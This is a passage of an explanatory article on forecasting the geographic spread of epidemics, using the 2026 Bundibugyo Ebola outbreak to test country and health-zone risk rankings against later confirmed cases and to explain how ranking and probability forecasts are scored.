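With 100 infections at the start, a 14-day doubling time and one in 100,000 people travelling each day, the first infected traveller is expected on day 78. If twice as many people travel, the expected arrival is one doubling time earlier, on day 64. As with the peak date, a fourfold error in the number of infections or travellers shifts the predicted arrival by two doubling times.

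Chance shifts the date of first arrival about as much, because the first infected traveller may come early or late. The standard deviation of the date is 1.28/r, or 1.85 doubling times. In this example that is 26 days, even if the forecaster knows everything else exactly.

The order in which a virus reaches cities is easier to predict than the dates. If city A receives three times as many travellers from the outbreak area as city B, the virus has a 75 per cent chance of reaching A first. This probability is w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)), where w is the number of those travellers each city receives, and it doesn't depend on the outbreak's size or growth rate. A forecaster who has overestimated cases tenfold can therefore still rank destinations correctly. The ranking assumes that infected people travel to the same places as everyone else, but the Ebola patients who went to Uganda for treatment in 2026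 did not.

*The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Global Contagion Phenomena* (Brockmann and Helbing, 2013) applies this reasoning by defining the effective distance from one place to the next as 1 − ln P, where P is the share of travellers leaving the first place who go to the second. A destination that takes a tenth of travellers is 3.3 units away, and one that takes a thousandth is 7.9. Distances along a route add up, so two steps of a tenth each make 6.6 units, less than a direct route taken by one traveller in a thousand. A distant city with a busy airport can therefore be effectively closer than a nearby town.

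When Brockmann and Helbing replaced geographic distance with effective distance, the complicated spread of SARS in 2003 and influenza in 2009 looked like a wave moving outward at a roughly steady speed. Effective distance predicted arrival times well. Forecasters can use it to estimate relative arrival times without knowing R0 or the recovery rate, but to give calendar dates they must also know the wave's speed, which depends on how fast the disease is growing.

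### Where Ebola went in 2014

The same approach works on a smaller scale without flight data. In *Regional Spread of Ebola Virus, West Africa, 2014*, Rainisch, Shankar and colleagues (2015) found that case counts, population and the distance between affected and unaffected areas could predict an area's risk of infection. Martin Meltzer, a member of the group, had led the CDC's projection of 550,000 cases. Estimates of relative risk can be right even when the projected total is badly wrong, because every area's risk rises or falls with the total.

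Spread outside Africa was rarer and depended less on ordinary travel. Fanelli, Parino and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk of international importation of Bundibugyo Ebola virus disease to Europe* that most patients who left Africa in 2014 did so on medical evacuation flights. In September, when Liberia had reported nearly 3,000 cases, one traveller carried the virus undetected from there to Dallas, Texas. Passenger data cannot predict evacuations because their destinations depend on the nationality of aid workers.

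### Country rankings in 2026

ECDC distinguishes absolute from relative risk in forecasts of where the 2026 epidemic would spread. Absolute risk is the probability that a case arrives in a country. Relative risk is a country's share of the total risk across all destinations. Most modellers published relative risks, which can be correct even if no case ever leaves the affected area.

Epistorm's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus — DRC · Spread Risk Assessment #1* (18 May 2026) combined airline data with estimates of short-distance commuting. It ranked the area around Beni in North Kivu first for spread risk, followed by Kasese in western Uganda. Beni was not among the seven health zones with confirmed cases that day, but it had cases by late June.

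Epistorm's own evidence of success was weaker. The group pointed to a Congolese patient who had sought treatment in western Uganda, but that patient had reached a hospital in Kampala on 11 May, a week before the ranking. Epistorm's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus — DRC · Spread Risk Assessment #2* (2026) also cited a case in Bukavu, in South Kivu, as validation, although the case was known when the group published. Agreement with known cases shows that a model is plausible, but only later cases can test its predictions.

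There are two rankings to test for countries further away. Epistorm's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus — DRC · Spread Risk Assessment #3* (2026) covers 197 destinations as of 26 May, and its *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus — DRC · Spread Risk Assessment #4* (2026) covers 208 as of 4 June, after the airport at the centre of the outbreak had reopened. The table compares them with the countries that had confirmed a case by 17 November, excluding evacuated patients. Where Epistorm gave no figure for a country, the table shows the highest figure the regional totals allow.

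| Country | Share on 26 May | Share on 4 June | Confirmed a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 23.5% | left out | no |
| Tanzania | 15.5% | 45.3% | no |
| Kenya | 14.8% | 10.4% | yes, in October |
| United Arab Emirates | 10.0% | 4.5% | no |
| South Sudan | at most 15.2% | 23.4% | no |
| Nigeria | at most 15.2% | at most 4.3% | yes, in October |
| France | at most 3.6% | at most 1.7% | yes, in June |

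Both rankings did well on Kenya, whose share on 4 June was about 22 times what it would have been if all 208 destinations had been equally likely. The French case was a doctor returning from a humanitarian mission, according to ABC News' *Ebola has spread from Congo to 4 other countries* (2026), and Epistorm had limited its estimates to the general population. The Nigerian patient had been to eastern Congo on business and travelled home through Uganda. A case in Nigeria was surprising but possible under the model.

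Tanzania and South Sudan together made up 69 per cent of the June ranking, and neither has confirmed a case. If the shares were right and the two October travellers were independent, the chance that both would go elsewhere was about 10 per cent. That counts against the June ranking, but two travellers are too few to reject it. Rwanda and Tanzania made up 39 per cent of the May ranking, and if those shares were right, the chance that both travellers would avoid the two countries was 37 per cent.

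The rankings also changed a great deal in nine days. Epistorm left Rwanda and Burundi out of the June version because their border policies were uncertain. Leaving them out could have raised Tanzania's share from 15.5 to at most about 25 per cent, but it rose to 45. The rest of the increase came from the reopened airport and from adding South Kivu and more of Uganda as sources. A ranking depends heavily on where the forecaster thinks infected people are, though not on how many there are.

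Missed cases could change how accurate the forecasts of geographic spread appear. ABC News reported that authorities confirmed most of the first cases abroad long after the patients had fallen ill or travelled. A sick traveller in South Sudan might never have been tested. In November the country was still preparing for a "potential" outbreak, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *South Sudan strengthens readiness for Bundibugyo virus disease* (2026).

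Two other groups relied on air travel alone. Fanelli and colleagues ranked France among the five most exposed European countries in all six of their scenarios, and France had Europe's only case that was not an evacuation. The ranking was right, but the traveller was not an ordinary passenger, and France has so many flights that almost any list would have put it near the top. *Early assessment of potential airline-mediated importation risk* used effective distance and named Belgium, France, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates as more likely gateways within 30 days. Of these, only France and Kenya have had a case, and Kenya's came in October, long after a 30-day period starting in the early weeks of the outbreak would have ended.

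### Health zones in Congo

Within Congo, forecasters had much better data on movement. Flowminder, a non-profit that analyses mobile phone records, followed phones that had been in the worst-affected health zones in early May and recorded where their owners spent the next three weeks. Flowminder's *Supporting surveillance and response priorities for the 2026 DRC Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026), published on 29 June, ranked the other zones by how much time these people spent there.

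Among the 30 zones most visited from Ituri province, 21 already had a confirmed case, compared with six of the next 30. This shows a clear link between travel and spread, but those cases had already occurred. The forecast concerns the zones still free of cases, and Flowminder named four that deserved particular attention. One was Makiso Kisangani, in the river port of Kisangani, which people visited often from both Ituri and North Kivu. The city had its first confirmed case shortly afterwards. By 26 August, seven health zones in Tshopo, its province, had cases, according to WHO.

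The humanitarian research group REACH (2026) had made a similar list a month earlier. It included Musienene in North Kivu, which received 5,088 recorded journeys from affected areas and had a confirmed case by 25 June. Goma was only 40th on Flowminder's Ituri list and Miti Murhesa, in South Kivu, was 122nd, although both had cases by the time Flowminder published.

On 17 July Flowminder published another ranking, of places visited from Kisangani. Among provinces with no cases yet, it highlighted zones in Maniema, Mongala, Bas-Uélé and Kinshasa. Bas-Uélé began reporting cases on 12 August. By 17 November the other three still had none, but the virus had reached Sud-Ubangi and Nord-Ubangi, which had no zones in the top 90.

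| Province without cases on 17 July | Flagged by Flowminder | Cases by 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| Bas-Uélé | yes | yes |
| Maniema | yes | no |
| Mongala | yes | no |
| Kinshasa | yes | no |
| Sud-Ubangi | no | yes |
| Nord-Ubangi | no | yes |

Four provinces picked at random from the 21 unaffected ones would have had about a 50% chance of including at least one of the three that the virus later reached, so on this test the ranking did no better than chance. The test is harsh, because travellers from other affected areas could have taken the virus to the two Ubangi provinces, and seven zones in those provinces lacked usable phone data. Flowminder had warned readers not to mistake missing data for low risk.

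From late August to early December, the virus spread to new zones much more slowly than it had over the summer, while daily cases stayed roughly level. Epistorm's *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) gives 31 affected zones on 13 June, and WHO counted 60 on 26 August, an average of one new zone every two or three days. The virus reached only nine more zones in the next 99 days. Of the 69 zones affected by 3 December, 45 still had active transmission, according to Xinhua's *Ebola outbreak tops 12,500 cases as response sees mixed progress* (2026). A forecast that assumed spread would continue at its summer pace would have predicted about 99 affected zones by that date.

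### Judging rankings and probabilities

A ranking succeeds if the outbreak reaches places near the top more often than places lower down, counting only places that had no cases when the forecaster published it. It should also beat a simple rule, such as choosing the nearest or most populous unaffected zones. Kisangani is an impressive success by this standard because it is hundreds of kilometres from the centre of the outbreak, whereas a zone next to Bunia would have been an easy choice without any phone data.

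Evaluators can compare forecasts more finely when each forecaster gives every place a share of the risk. They multiply the shares each forecaster gave to the places the disease reached, and the forecaster with the larger product did better. If the disease reached Kenya and Nigeria, a forecaster who gave Kenya 15 per cent scores higher than one who gave it 10, other shares being equal, and anyone who gave Nigeria almost nothing scores far lower.

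Absolute probabilities of arrival are harder to get right because they depend on how many people are infected. Suppose a forecaster gives South Sudan a 70 per cent chance of a case by December. If the country's share of exported cases is 23.4 per cent, as in Epistorm's June ranking, a 70 per cent chance requires an average of about five exported cases among all the ranked destinations. With only two, the chance is 37 per cent. If the forecaster has overestimated the epidemic fourfold, the correct figure is 26 per cent. Such an error has less effect on the date of arrival, which depends on the logarithm of the epidemic's size, and none on the order of arrival, but it can change the probability of arrival by a fixed date almost in proportion.

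The absence of a case in South Sudan would not prove a 70 per cent forecast wrong, because events with a 70 per cent chance fail to happen three times in ten. Such forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. If no case occurred, the 70 per cent forecast would score 0.49 and a 37 per cent forecast would score 0.14. Evaluators need many such forecasts to judge a forecaster. If ten independent events each had a 70 per cent chance, four or fewer would occur only about 5 per cent of the time. Arrivals in neighbouring countries are not independent, since a larger epidemic raises the risk for all of them, so ten countries in one epidemic provide less evidence than ten separate epidemics.

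Very low probabilities are the hardest to check. ECDC estimated in June that a group of 100 travellers from the affected area would have a 0.41 per cent chance of including an infected person. At that rate, about 17,000 people would have to travel for the chance of an importation to reach one half. The estimate did not cover health workers, so the French doctor's case is not evidence against it. Until many thousands of ordinary passengers have travelled, the absence of other cases in the European Union is almost as likely if ECDC's figure was several times too high as if it was right.
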